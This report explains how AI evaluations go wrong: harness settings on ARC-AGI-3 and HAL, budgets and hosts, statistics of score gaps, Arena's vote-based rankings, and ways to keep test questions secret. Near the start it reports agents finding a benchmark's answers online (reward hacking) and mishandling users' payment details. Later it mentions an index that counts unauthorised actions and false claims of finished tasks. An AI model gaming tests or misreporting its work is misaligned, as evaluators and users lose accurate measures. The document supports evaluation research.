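The HAL team then used Docent, a program that uses language models to search transcripts for behaviour a researcher has described. The main analysis covered 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks: CORE-Bench Hard, SciCode (scientific programming) and AssistantBench (finding information on the web).

Some problems were in the comparison itself. In AssistantBench, an agent is supposed to return a blank answer if it can't find the information. The harness's instructions were different, so some models explained why they had no answer, and the scorer marked those explanations wrong. On all three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in about 40% of failed tasks. The obstacle didn't necessarily cause each failure, but some of what looks like inability is probably the result of a faulty setup.

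The worst fault was in a harness for TAU-bench Airline, a test of customer service. The harness came from the benchmark's official code and included worked examples to guide the model, some of which were questions from the test. The scores showed no sign of this. The team discovered it only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

The transcripts also showed differences between systems with the same score. An agent that declines to answer gets zero, and so does one that fails and leaks a user's credit card details. The researchers found agents that booked flights with the wrong card. In eight cases on AssistantBench, agents found the benchmark's answers online, a form of reward hacking. Agents that checked their own work, for instance by writing tests, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This correlation may not be causal, since an agent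 may have more opportunity to check its work when a task is going well.

To validate the method, the team read a sample of the transcripts that Docent had flagged. This measures how often Docent flagged a transcript wrongly, but not how many cases it missed, so the counts are best read as minimums.

HAL's home page now lists 26,597 attempts, but the team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. Its rankings cover models from 2025, which buyers have largely replaced. But a year later, the harness affected results for the newest models at least as much.

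### ARC-AGI-3 and the thirty-point gap

ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people needed. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, gave all models the same plain harness because it believes this makes comparisons fairer and weaknesses easier to see.

In July 2026, OpenAI objected to the official results, in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the harness. First, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again every time. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once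 the history passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI reran the public games with settings like those in its own products, which kept the model's reasoning between moves and compacted older context instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the experiment is persuasive because it changed two identifiable settings and used the same model. There seems to be no good reason for a test of learning to discard a model's plans after every move.

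ARC Prize says it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The article also describes a dispute over whether the official test used an older interface to OpenAI's models that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If it did, the test conditions were less equal than they looked, because the same harness can work differently with different companies' interfaces.

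For OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The table gives the results on the semi-private games, with costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

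| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Reasoning effort greatly affects scores in the Standard harness and barely affects them in the adapter, so a researcher studying the value of reasoning would reach opposite conclusions from the two. Standard scores also don't rise steadily with effort, since a model using no reasoning scores twice as high as one using a little. The adapter is cheaper at every effort level. Surprisingly, the highest effort costs the least in both harnesses, presumably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves.

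ARC Prize defends keeping both on the grounds that they measure different things. The Standard harness tests how models compare when each must decide for itself what to remember, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI (a system able to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human) should manage under those conditions. The adapter tests how well a model plays when it uses the memory features its developer designed for it. A company planning to use Astra through OpenAI's service should probably look at the adapter score, because the company would have those features too.

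Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate the difference between models. OpenAI "declared the AGI era" based on the 99.9% score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Comparing that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness, gives a rise of 92 points between two OpenAI models. With the official harness for both, the rise is 55 points. That is still a huge improvement, and ARC Prize calls it a step change, but it also says a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

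The gap remained after GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it did so with the adapter and scored 70.3% in the Standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% in the Standard harness. The two models are nearly level with the adapter but about 20 points apart in the Standard harness, partly because a test can't separate models that both score close to its maximum. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Standard ranking with 81.2%, but Faisal gives no adapter score for it, so we can't tell from his figures which of the three is best when each has its own developer's features.

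Some harnesses do more than either of these. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in one called PRO-LONG, which gave the model a sandbox for running code. The model wrote a set of tools for each game, including a program that solved mazes. ARC Prize treats the result as the performance of the model and its tools together. Every choice of harness makes the comparison with humans unequal in some way. ARC Prize points out that the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, but they could remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, which the first official harness prevented the models from doing.

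### Equal budgets, machines and hosts

Even with the same harness, a comparison between two systems may be unfair if their token budgets differ. In the British cyber test, a tenfold increase in the token budget produced a gain of up to 59%. OpenAI's account is unclear about whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. A system that began at 20% would reach about 32% with a relative gain, or 79% with a gain in points. Either way, a model tested at 100 million tokens would have a large advantage over one tested at 10 million.

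A tester who gives two systems an equal budget has to decide whether to measure it in tokens, dollars or time, and each has problems. Companies count tokens in different ways, so a million tokens is not quite the same allowance for two models. Prices can change when the model doesn't. OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release, which would have moved it on any chart of accuracy against dollars. The choice of unit can also change the results. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens, but in only one when they counted dollars. They warn that their timings may be unrepresentative, because a model's host may slow down a tester who sends many requests at once.

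A memory cap on the test machine can also distort a comparison more than the slowdown from strict isolation does. If one agent installs a large software library and another writes the few lines it needs, a small machine may stop only the first, although both approaches would work on an ordinary laptop. The cap then changes what the test measures. Testers can check for this by counting the failures that hit a time or memory limit and repeating those attempts on a larger machine.

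Systems tested under the same model name can also differ. Developers let people download open-weight models, and many companies may sell access to the same one. A host may save memory through quantisation, which means storing the model's numbers with less precision. Kapoor and colleagues found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, could by default supply different quantisations under one model name. Some hosts also replaced the model behind a name without telling anyone. The international network warns that hosts may serve the same model "with materially different capabilities" because of quantisation, software bugs or shorter limits on the text it can process. Neither source measures how much a change of host lowers a score, so a tester can't simply correct for it.

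The network suggests running a few tasks first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. A large shortfall may mean that the host is serving a damaged version of the model or, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show, that the developer used a better harness. The check therefore works only if the tester can copy the developer's setup. For open-weight models, running the same tasks in the same harness through two or three hosts is more reliable. At a minimum, the published result should name the host and the date.

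### Is a five-point lead real?

Suppose a tester has done all this and runs two systems on the same 200 tasks. A solves 124 of them (62%) and B solves 114 (57%), so a leaderboard would list A first, five percentage points ahead. But another 200 tasks of the same type would have given slightly different scores, and A might not have led.

The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a result and the value it would settle at with unlimited tasks. If the tester treats the two sets of results as independent samples, the standard error of the gap is

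√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.57 × 0.43 / 200) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side, here from about −5 to +15 points. The results are compatible with a big lead for A and with a small lead for B.

This calculation wastes information, because both systems attempted the same tasks. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't help to tell A and B apart, so the tester should look at the tasks where their results differ.

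| | B solved it | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A solved it | 99 | 25 |
| A failed | 15 | 61 |

A alone solved 25 tasks and B alone solved 15. The gap is still (25 − 15) / 200, or five points, but the standard error is now

√(25 + 15 − (25 − 15)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 points. The interval shrinks to between about −1 and +11 points. It still includes zero. Put another way, if A and B were equally good, each of the 40 tasks that separate them would be like the toss of a fair coin, and 40 tosses give a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time. The tester has some evidence that A is better, but not enough to settle the ranking.

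Pairing lets a tester detect a difference with fewer tasks. If the same pattern continued, the paired method would need about 300 tasks to produce an interval that excludes zero, while the unpaired method would need about 740. The tester can use the paired method only if the platform keeps the result for each task. Readers of a leaderboard that publishes only percentages have to use the weaker, unpaired method.

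CORE-Bench Hard has only 45 tasks, so the unpaired standard error of the difference between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 is about 10 points. Opus 4.1's 9-point lead in CORE-Agent could therefore easily be due to chance, and it doesn't show that the newer model was worse. Opus 4.5's 36-point lead in Claude Code is more than three standard errors, which chance is very unlikely to explain.

Real comparisons are less certain than the formula suggests, for two more reasons. First, the formula assumes that each task is independent evidence, but the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from just 12 projects, and a model that does well on one project's code may gain on dozens of problems together. Second, a model's results vary from run to run. The international network notes that this happens even at the setting meant to make answers most repeatable, partly because of how the host groups requests.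 Averaging several runs of each task reduces this variation but doesn't make up for having too few tasks.

The standard error only measures how much a score would vary with new tasks in the same harness, on the same machines and with the same budget. A tester could run 10,000 tasks, get a tiny standard error, and still see the ranking reverse in another harness.

### What each success costs

If A and B are too close to separate by accuracy, price may decide between them. Suppose that A's 200 attempts cost $300 and B's cost $150. Dividing by the number of solved tasks gives $2.42 per success for A and $1.32 for B. These figures include the money spent on failures, since a user pays for those too. A solves ten more tasks than B for an additional $150, or $15 per extra success, which is much more than either average. That may be a bargain if each task would otherwise take an engineer an afternoon,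 but poor value if a failed task can wait.

In the CORE-Bench results, Opus 4.5 cost about $8.90 per solved task in CORE-Agent and $2.50 in Claude Code. A buyer who saw only the first figure would think the model cost more than three times what it does in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model, cost about $2.40 per solved task in Claude Code, but it solved only 28 tasks to Opus 4.5's 35. The two models look almost equal on cost per solved task alone, so a fair comparison needs accuracy as well. According to the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, these costs leave out the discounts companies give for repeated text, so users may pay less.

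For dangerous abilities, the same calculation can show that a low score is worrying. If each independent attempt at an attack costs $20 and succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker should expect to spend $400 for one success. A reader who sees only "5%" might dismiss the threat, so OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success where repeated attempts make it possible to measure. The figure can mislead if it is averaged over many different tasks. An agent that always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same average success rate, but spending more on attempts won't help it solve the others.

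Recent coding results show that systems with similar accuracy can differ widely in cost. A benchmark hosted by the data company Snorkel AI tests whether agents can keep extending a program without letting the code deteriorate, and checks their work at 196 checkpoints. By the strictest measure, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, at its extra-high setting, passed 16.3% of the checkpoints at a cost of $3.87 per checkpoint. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, at medium effort, passed 14.3% at $0.99 per checkpoint. The difference in accuracy is four checkpoints, well within chance, but each pass cost about $24 with GPT-6 Astra and $7 with Claude Opus 5.5. Each model ran in its own developer's harness, so the results compare whole systems, and a buyer can't assume that either model would cost the same in another harness.

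The dollar figures also leave out the work of telling successes from failures. A benchmark's scorer does this for free, but a programmer using either system at these pass rates would have to find the one good result among six or seven, and the time spent could easily cost more than the tokens.

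## How do platforms that rank systems by users' votes work, and what distorts the ranking?

Many requests to AI systems, such as for a wedding toast or an explanation of a tax rule, have no test that a program could run, so voting platforms have the user judge the answers. The best known is Arena, which began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later took the name LMArena. A user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site names the models only after the vote, according to *Arena (AI platform)*. Because users keep writing new prompts, developers can't simply train a model on a fixed list of questions.

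Other platforms use a similar design for different kinds of work. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), people play two browser games that different coding agents built for the same task, then vote on which is better. The platform shows the games in random order and hides the agents' identities until it has stored the vote. A vote that the games are tied or both bad counts as half a win for each agent.

### From votes to ratings

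Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a rating *R* and predicts the result of any pairing:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

The chance that a voter prefers one model to another depends only on the difference between their ratings. A gap of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, according to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026). The gaps between leading models are far smaller. In the text ranking for 16–22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Neon was third with 1513, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary. The chance that a voter prefers Carbon to Neon is therefore 1/(1 + 10^((1513 − 1527)/400)), or about 52%. Even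 against a model in 18th place with 1490 points, Carbon should win only 55% of the time.

Arena calculates the ratings from the votes. With two models, if A wins 60 votes out of 100, the gap between their ratings is 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points. With hundreds of models, a program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Beating a strong opponent then raises a model's rating more than beating a weak one.

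News reports often call the results Elo scores, after the rating system used in chess. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out that Elo gives recent games more weight, while Arena's calculation borrows only Elo's scale and assumes that each model stays the same. If a company changed a model without changing its name, Arena's rating would average the old and new versions.

Each rating has a margin of error. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4 from 72,099, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). A two-point lead means winning about 50.3% of head-to-head votes, and distinguishing that from a tie would take over 100,000 votes between those two models alone. Arena therefore publishes a "rank spread" next to each rank, which gives the best and worst ranks possible within the margins of error.

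### What the formula assumes

Bradley–Terry gives each model a single strength, so one overall rating can't describe a model that writes good code and bad poetry. The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that no voter has compared. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, each rating gap is 100 points, and A should beat C 76% of the time. The platform therefore needs far fewer votes, but people's preferences may not follow the rule. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests the axiom behind it on Arena's public votes and reports that it fails for similar models. One possible reason is that a small update might win nearly every comparison with its predecessor, because their answers are otherwise the same, yet do no better than the predecessor against a rival's model.

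The ratings also depend on which comparisons enter the calculation. Arena gives less weight to pairings that appear often, so showing some models more often is not a serious problem in itself. But weighting cannot make up for results that someone withheld because they were bad.

Finally, voters have to be honest. A voter who recognises a model, perhaps by asking for its name, can vote for it regardless of the answers. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the platform has filtered out conversations in which users try to reveal a model's identity (under 4% of votes) and, since September 2025, users with statistically unusual voting patterns. *Leaderboard Hacking* nevertheless describes a method of strategic voting that requires few resources, and argues that even a leaderboard run in good faith is vulnerable if it relies on Bradley–Terry. The paper compares the system to a Borda count,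 an election method in which a candidate's score depends on how many rivals voters rank below it. In such an election, a party can change the winner by nominating extra candidates, and a company can do something similar by entering more models.

### Private variants and the luckiest of ten

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. The study combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of its authors worked at Cohere, which had entered several of its own models in Arena, so they had a commercial stake and access to data that other researchers lacked. They began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models to voters unusually rarely.

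Arena let companies test unreleased models under code names and left these tests out of its published data. To find them, the team collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. It attributed 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google, plus another 16 from Meta in Arena's separate ranking for image understanding. It found no private tests by academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its own maker, and Meta's may be unusually high because the period fell just before the release of its Llama 4 models.

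A company that tests many variants can choose to publish only the best score, which will probably be too high. Suppose ten variants are equally good and each rating has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations, or about 15 points, above the variants' true rating. The expected overestimate is about 6 points with 2 variants, 20 with 27, and 22 with 50. In the November ranking, 15 extra points would have lifted the seventh-placed model, which had 1503, into third place.

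If the variants differ in quality, choosing the best also brings a real improvement, and there is nothing wrong with a company releasing its best model. But the published score then combines that improvement with luck, and readers can't separate the two without knowing how many variants the company tried and how they scored.

Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena itself by secretly entering the same small Cohere model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, or a standard deviation of about 10. With errors that large, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so the 17-point gap is unsurprising. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, but that gap could include a real difference in quality.

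The paper's simulations are less convincing. In one place they show a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another a gain of about 50 from testing 20. Testing more variants should raise the expected top score, so the two figures can't come from the same assumptions.

### Unequal data and disappearing models

Every comparison also gives developers a user's prompt, which they can use to improve their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while the developers of 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small start-up. Developers also received more data when they tested more variants. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

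This data is valuable partly because users repeat prompts. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the next month. To estimate how much the data helps, the team trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. They tested the copies against a Llama model on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, the copy with the most Arena data scored slightly lower than the one with none. Training on Arena data seems to have improved the model's answers to Arena-style prompts without making it more knowledgeable.

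The team also found that 205 of the 243 models had, without any announcement, almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and 88–89% of open ones. Retirement can distort a rating when users' prompts change. If voters start asking for more code, a strong coding model that has already left the site can't benefit from the change. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through reordered the ranking. This shows that retirement can distort a ranking, but not how much it changed Arena's.

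### The platform's reply

The platform answered in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It accepted some of the recommendations and disputed several of the claims.

| Criticism | LMArena's reply | How far the reply meets it |
|---|---|---|
| An unstated policy gave a few companies private tests | The policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could use it. Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI | It weakens the charge of favouritism. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, so the old text was probably unclear |
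| Private testing can add 100 points | The figure depends on an arbitrary setting in a simulation. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks as new votes arrive | It meets the claim about size and concedes that the bias exists |
| The same model can get two different scores | The margins of error overlap | True, but a company that publishes its best score benefits from exactly these errors |
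| Open models get only 8.8% of the data | The share is 40.9%, because the lower figure omits open-weight models such as Llama | Mostly a dispute about categories. The paper's shares for open-weight and fully open models add up to 38.6% |
| Large companies' models appear more often | The site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience | It explains the imbalance, but those companies still get more data |
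| Arena data can improve results by 112% | The experiment used Arena-Hard and a model as judge, not Arena and its voters | Correct. The experiment suggests an advantage on Arena without measuring it |
| Models disappear without notice | LMArena will mark retired models | Yes. The platform now keeps a public list |
| Arena should publish every private score | It publishes results only for models that the public can use | No |

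The two sides disagree less about the selection effect than it seems. The earlier calculation gives a bonus of 11 points from 50 tests if each rating has a standard deviation of about 5 points instead of 10. More votes reduce the standard deviation, so the bonus is small when every variant collects thousands of votes and larger when a company chooses after a short test.

As LMArena also points out, new votes reduce the bias, but they do so gradually. If Arena keeps 3,000 early votes and adds 2,000 new ones, a 15-point bonus falls to about 9 points. By then, the company may already have announced its model's rank.

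### Which Llama 4 did people vote on?

In April 2025, Meta's entry on the LMArena leaderboard was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version customised to appeal to human voters, rather than the Llama 4 Maverick that people could download. More votes would not have solved this problem. Willison (2025) quotes the platform's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, and that Meta's interpretation of the rules did not match what the platform expected. LMArena added the downloadable version to the site, published more than 2,000 comparisons and changed its policy.

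The rating may have been accurate for the experimental version, but people took it as evidence about another system. In terms of the eight-part sandbox, Meta and its readers had different ideas of the system under test. Similar confusion can arise over a harness or a host, and Arena now labels some of these differences. For example, its coding leaderboard lists OpenAI models run in the Codex harness separately.

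Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out a policy for companies that want a launch-day score for a model available only on Arena. The company must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, release it within two weeks, and keep it accessible for at least 30 days. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. This is a reasonable response to the Llama 4 case, but Arena may struggle to detect a substitution when the company runs the model on its own servers.

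### What a vote measures

A vote records which answer one person preferred after reading both. Whether it also measures the quality of the answers (its construct validity) depends on what the person can check. A programmer can run the code, but someone who asks about a tax rule usually doesn't know it, and may choose the wrong answer if it sounds more confident. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that these leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. That seems too strong for prompts whose results users can test, but it fairly describes the risk for other prompts.

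An answer's appearance also affects votes, and even a small effect can change the ranking. If voters chose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a model that always wrote the longer answer would gain about 35 points, almost the gap between first and 18th place in November 2026.

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced "style control" to separate appearance from substance. It estimates how much votes are influenced by differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text, then adjusts the ratings for those effects. The adjustment can also remove credit for useful content that makes an answer longer, and it doesn't account for flattery or a confident tone.

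Voters are volunteers who chose to visit the site. Singh and colleagues describe them as leaning towards software developers, with an interest in puzzles and mathematics. One published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The group also changes over time, and a model's overall rating can change because different people are voting. Prompts in languages other than English, for example, rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Arena's rankings for particular occupations, or for the 5.5% of prompts it classes as expert, would be more useful to a hospital or a law firm, though they rest on fewer votes.

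New ways of collecting votes can introduce new biases. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In these votes, users favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena began counting these votes in May, after adding a correction for each bias.

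Arena has also started to rank systems without asking for votes. Its *Product Changelog* describes AutoEvals, which launched in July 2026 and uses models trained on millions of past votes to judge new answers. This is faster, but the judges probably learn the voters' biases as well. Another ranking, Agent Arena, is based on what happens while agents work for real users, such as whether a user has to correct them. Arena redefined that measure in September because it gave credit only for fixing a mistake after a correction, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, while those that were right the first time got no credit. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which counts unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task.

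### Rules, money and ownership in late 2026

Arena still lets companies test several variants of a model before release, "subject to our system's constraints". It gives the company the results privately and then removes the variant. The company may withdraw an unreleased model from testing, but nobody can stop the test of a public one. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and doesn't require companies to disclose how many they tried, so the two strongest recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* remain unmet. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside just over 400 public models.

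LMArena's main protection against selection is to label some scores as not yet final. Its earlier policy marked scores as provisional only if more than 10 models had been in private testing at the same time. In September 2025, the platform began marking the score of every model it had tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. This covers many more cases, but the current policy doesn't specify how many votes are enough, although the platform promised 2,000 new votes in its 2025 reply.

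Companies that test heavily also keep their advantage in data, because Arena shares conversations from private tests with the developer. Arena requires at least one public model in every comparison and only public models in at least 20% of comparisons, so unreleased models can appear in up to 80%. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, stated that new and leading models might appear more often. The later text mentions only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

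Arena is now a large business. The researchers had set up a company by April 2025, according to Contrary Research. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). In October it raised another $200 million at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its annualised revenue had grown from $30 million in January to $100 million by June, a figure that Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, attributes to its paid evaluation service.

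The customers for that service include the developers whose models Arena ranks. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that they pay according to the number of comparisons, votes and prompts they use, so Arena earns more when a company tests more variants. Arena is a third-party evaluator by the plain definition, but it has a financial reason not to limit private testing. This doesn't prove that Arena has favoured a customer. It has published its ranking code and releases part of its voting data, so outsiders can check how it turns those votes into ratings, but not how many private scores a company saw before choosing one to publish.

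## Can test questions stay secret when the system belongs to someone else?

Arena loses little by sharing its users' prompts with developers, because people keep writing new ones. An evaluator who has spent months writing 200 questions can't replace them so easily. Sending them to a model on its developer's servers gives the developer the whole test in readable form, and a later model may do well because it was trained on the questions.

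The evaluator could instead run the model on their own machines, using its weights, the numbers that training produces. This is easy with an open-weight model, but anyone who holds a proprietary model's weights can copy the model or use it without paying. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

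In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) say that a model's owner and an outside evaluator have a mutual privacy problem if each needs information that the other wants to hide. In the simplest case, the evaluator needs to run the owner's private weights, and the owner needs the evaluator's secret questions to run the model on them. The definition also counts assurances as information, such as proof that the tested model is the one customers get.

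Evaluators may want to hide questions to prevent contamination, or because a test of hacking or biological knowledge may contain dangerous material. They may also want to hide how they grade, since a developer who knows the metric can train a model to score well on it.

It is unclear how often questions leak through testing. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models, but it concerned mathematics benchmarks in general. They cite no case of a developer training on questions sent by an outside evaluator, though evaluators usually couldn't rule it out.

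### Whom each side has to trust

| Arrangement | Whom the evaluator must trust | Whom the developer must trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions sent over an interface, with a promise not to log them | The developer, including its ability to avoid accidents | Nobody new, because the weights stay at home | The evaluator can't check the promise |
| System uploaded to a closed testbed or offline competition | The host, unless the evaluator runs it | The host, which holds the system | Developers rarely hand over valuable models |
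| Questions published with scrambled answers | Nobody, if the answers are hard enough to guess | Nobody | The questions are public, and only exact answers count |
| Model and questions both placed in an enclave | The chip maker, the software and whoever verifies it | The same parties | Both sides have to review code and agree on terms |

Outside testers usually rely on the system owner's promise not to log their prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that such promises and contracts have long kept testers' prompts confidential. But a forgotten debugging log could still record the prompts, possibly without either side noticing.

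ARC Prize plans for some exposure by keeping more than one hidden set. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the original ARC-AGI test, because sending the fully held-out version through OpenAI's interface could have exposed it. The ARC-AGI-2 result that Google DeepMind (2026) published for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May also comes from a semi-private set. If the two sets are equally difficult, a much higher score on the semi-private set would suggest contamination. ARC Prize can't make this comparison for a model it can reach only through the developer's servers.

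An offline competition reverses the arrangement by having entrants send their programs to the tester. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning contests, can run uploaded programs on hidden data with the internet switched off. The questions never reach the entrants' machines, though someone who submits many times can still learn a little from the scores. This suits small models that entrants are willing to upload, but not GPT-6 Astra, which a contestant can't call without a network and OpenAI is unlikely to upload. NIST similarly uses a closed testbed to run volunteers' models on unseen data.

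An outside host may hold both the test questions and the model. *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on private benchmarks, describes this option, then an alternative that relies on protected hardware instead of the host's promise of secrecy. It explains that this alternative became practical for language models only recently, because earlier enclaves had too little memory and newer graphics chips removed that limit. The evaluator could also run the test at the developer's site, but *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes on-site testing as both the preferred format and "currently unfeasible".

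### An early idea: publish the answers in scrambled form

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to publish a test on a dangerous subject without publishing the answers. It relies on hashing, which websites also use to store passwords. A program calculates a string of characters, called a hash, from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the text.

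In Bricman's scheme, several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor sends each expert the others' questions, and the experts send back hashes of their answers. The auditor never sees a readable answer. It keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes agree. The auditor publishes the questions and hashes, so anyone can run a model, hash its answers and count the matches.

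The method cannot give partial credit, and every question needs one exact answer, because even "Sodium chloride" and "sodium chloride." produce completely different hashes. The answer must also be hard to guess, because an attacker can hash a list of guesses and look for a match. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute on one processor core. Checking 10,000 chemical names would then take a week on one core, but only ten minutes on 1,000 cores. Using a language model to put the most likely names first would shorten the search further.

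Hashmarks are designed to keep dangerous answers from the public, but a developer can still read every question and train its model on the subject. Hiding only the answers is therefore of limited use to an evaluator worried about contamination.

### How an enclave keeps both secrets

An enclave puts the model and the questions on one machine that neither side can inspect. The method must hide the data from whoever operates the machine and prove to both sides which software will handle their secrets.

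Secrecy depends on the chip, which creates a temporary key each time an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key disappears when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything written to disk. Someone who copied the memory or removed the disk would get only encrypted data.

The proof, called attestation, starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control. The chip then signs the list of hashes, which covers every layer from the firmware to the testing program.

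An evaluator who receives this list checks three things before sending any questions:

1. The signature must come from a genuine chip.
2. The list must contain a random number that the evaluator has just chosen, so that nobody can reuse an old list.
3. Every hash must match the one for the software that the evaluator expects.

For the third check, the evaluator must know the correct hashes. Trask and colleagues therefore want the software to have reproducible builds, so that anyone who compiles the public source code gets a bit-for-bit identical program with the same hash. Without this, the evaluator knows that the enclave is running some fixed program but can't tell which one. The signed list also includes a new public key made inside the enclave. The evaluator uses this key to set up the encrypted connection, so the questions can't end up on a different machine.

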